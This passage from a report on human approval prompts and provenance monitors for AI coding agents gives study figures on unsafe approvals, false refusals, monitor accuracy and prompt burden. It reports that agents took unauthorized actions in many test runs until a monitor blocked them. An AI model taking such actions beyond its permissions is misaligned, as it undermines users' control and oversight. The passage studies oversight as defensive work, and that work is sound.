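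Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence instead of listing the steps lowered unsafe approvals by another 7.9 points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With 20 people per design, the experiment was too small to establish whether stating the consequence helps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on a chain of several steps, whichever of the two designs they used.

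The better prompts also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas a real user might see one unsafe request in a hundred. If people behaved the same way at that rate, those using the last design would refuse about 14 harmless requests in every hundred and have a three-in-four chance of stopping the unsafe one. But people who almost never see an unsafe request would probably stop looking for one.

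The prompt's statement also has to be correct, and in the experiment it always was. In real use, it would come from a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. If the agent reads the sources *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and writes a new file *z*′, the monitor records for the new file at least the combined origins of everything the agent read:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

In a separate test, the monitor recognized 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions without human review, the number of runs in which an agent did something unauthorized fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The monitor needs a full record of what the agent did, which many tools don't provide.

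Detailed prompts are practical only if there are few of them. At 33 seconds each, the 200 prompts in the earlier example of five coding sessions would take almost two hours to answer. With persistent grants for exact commands, the developer would see 15 prompts and spend about eight minutes on them.
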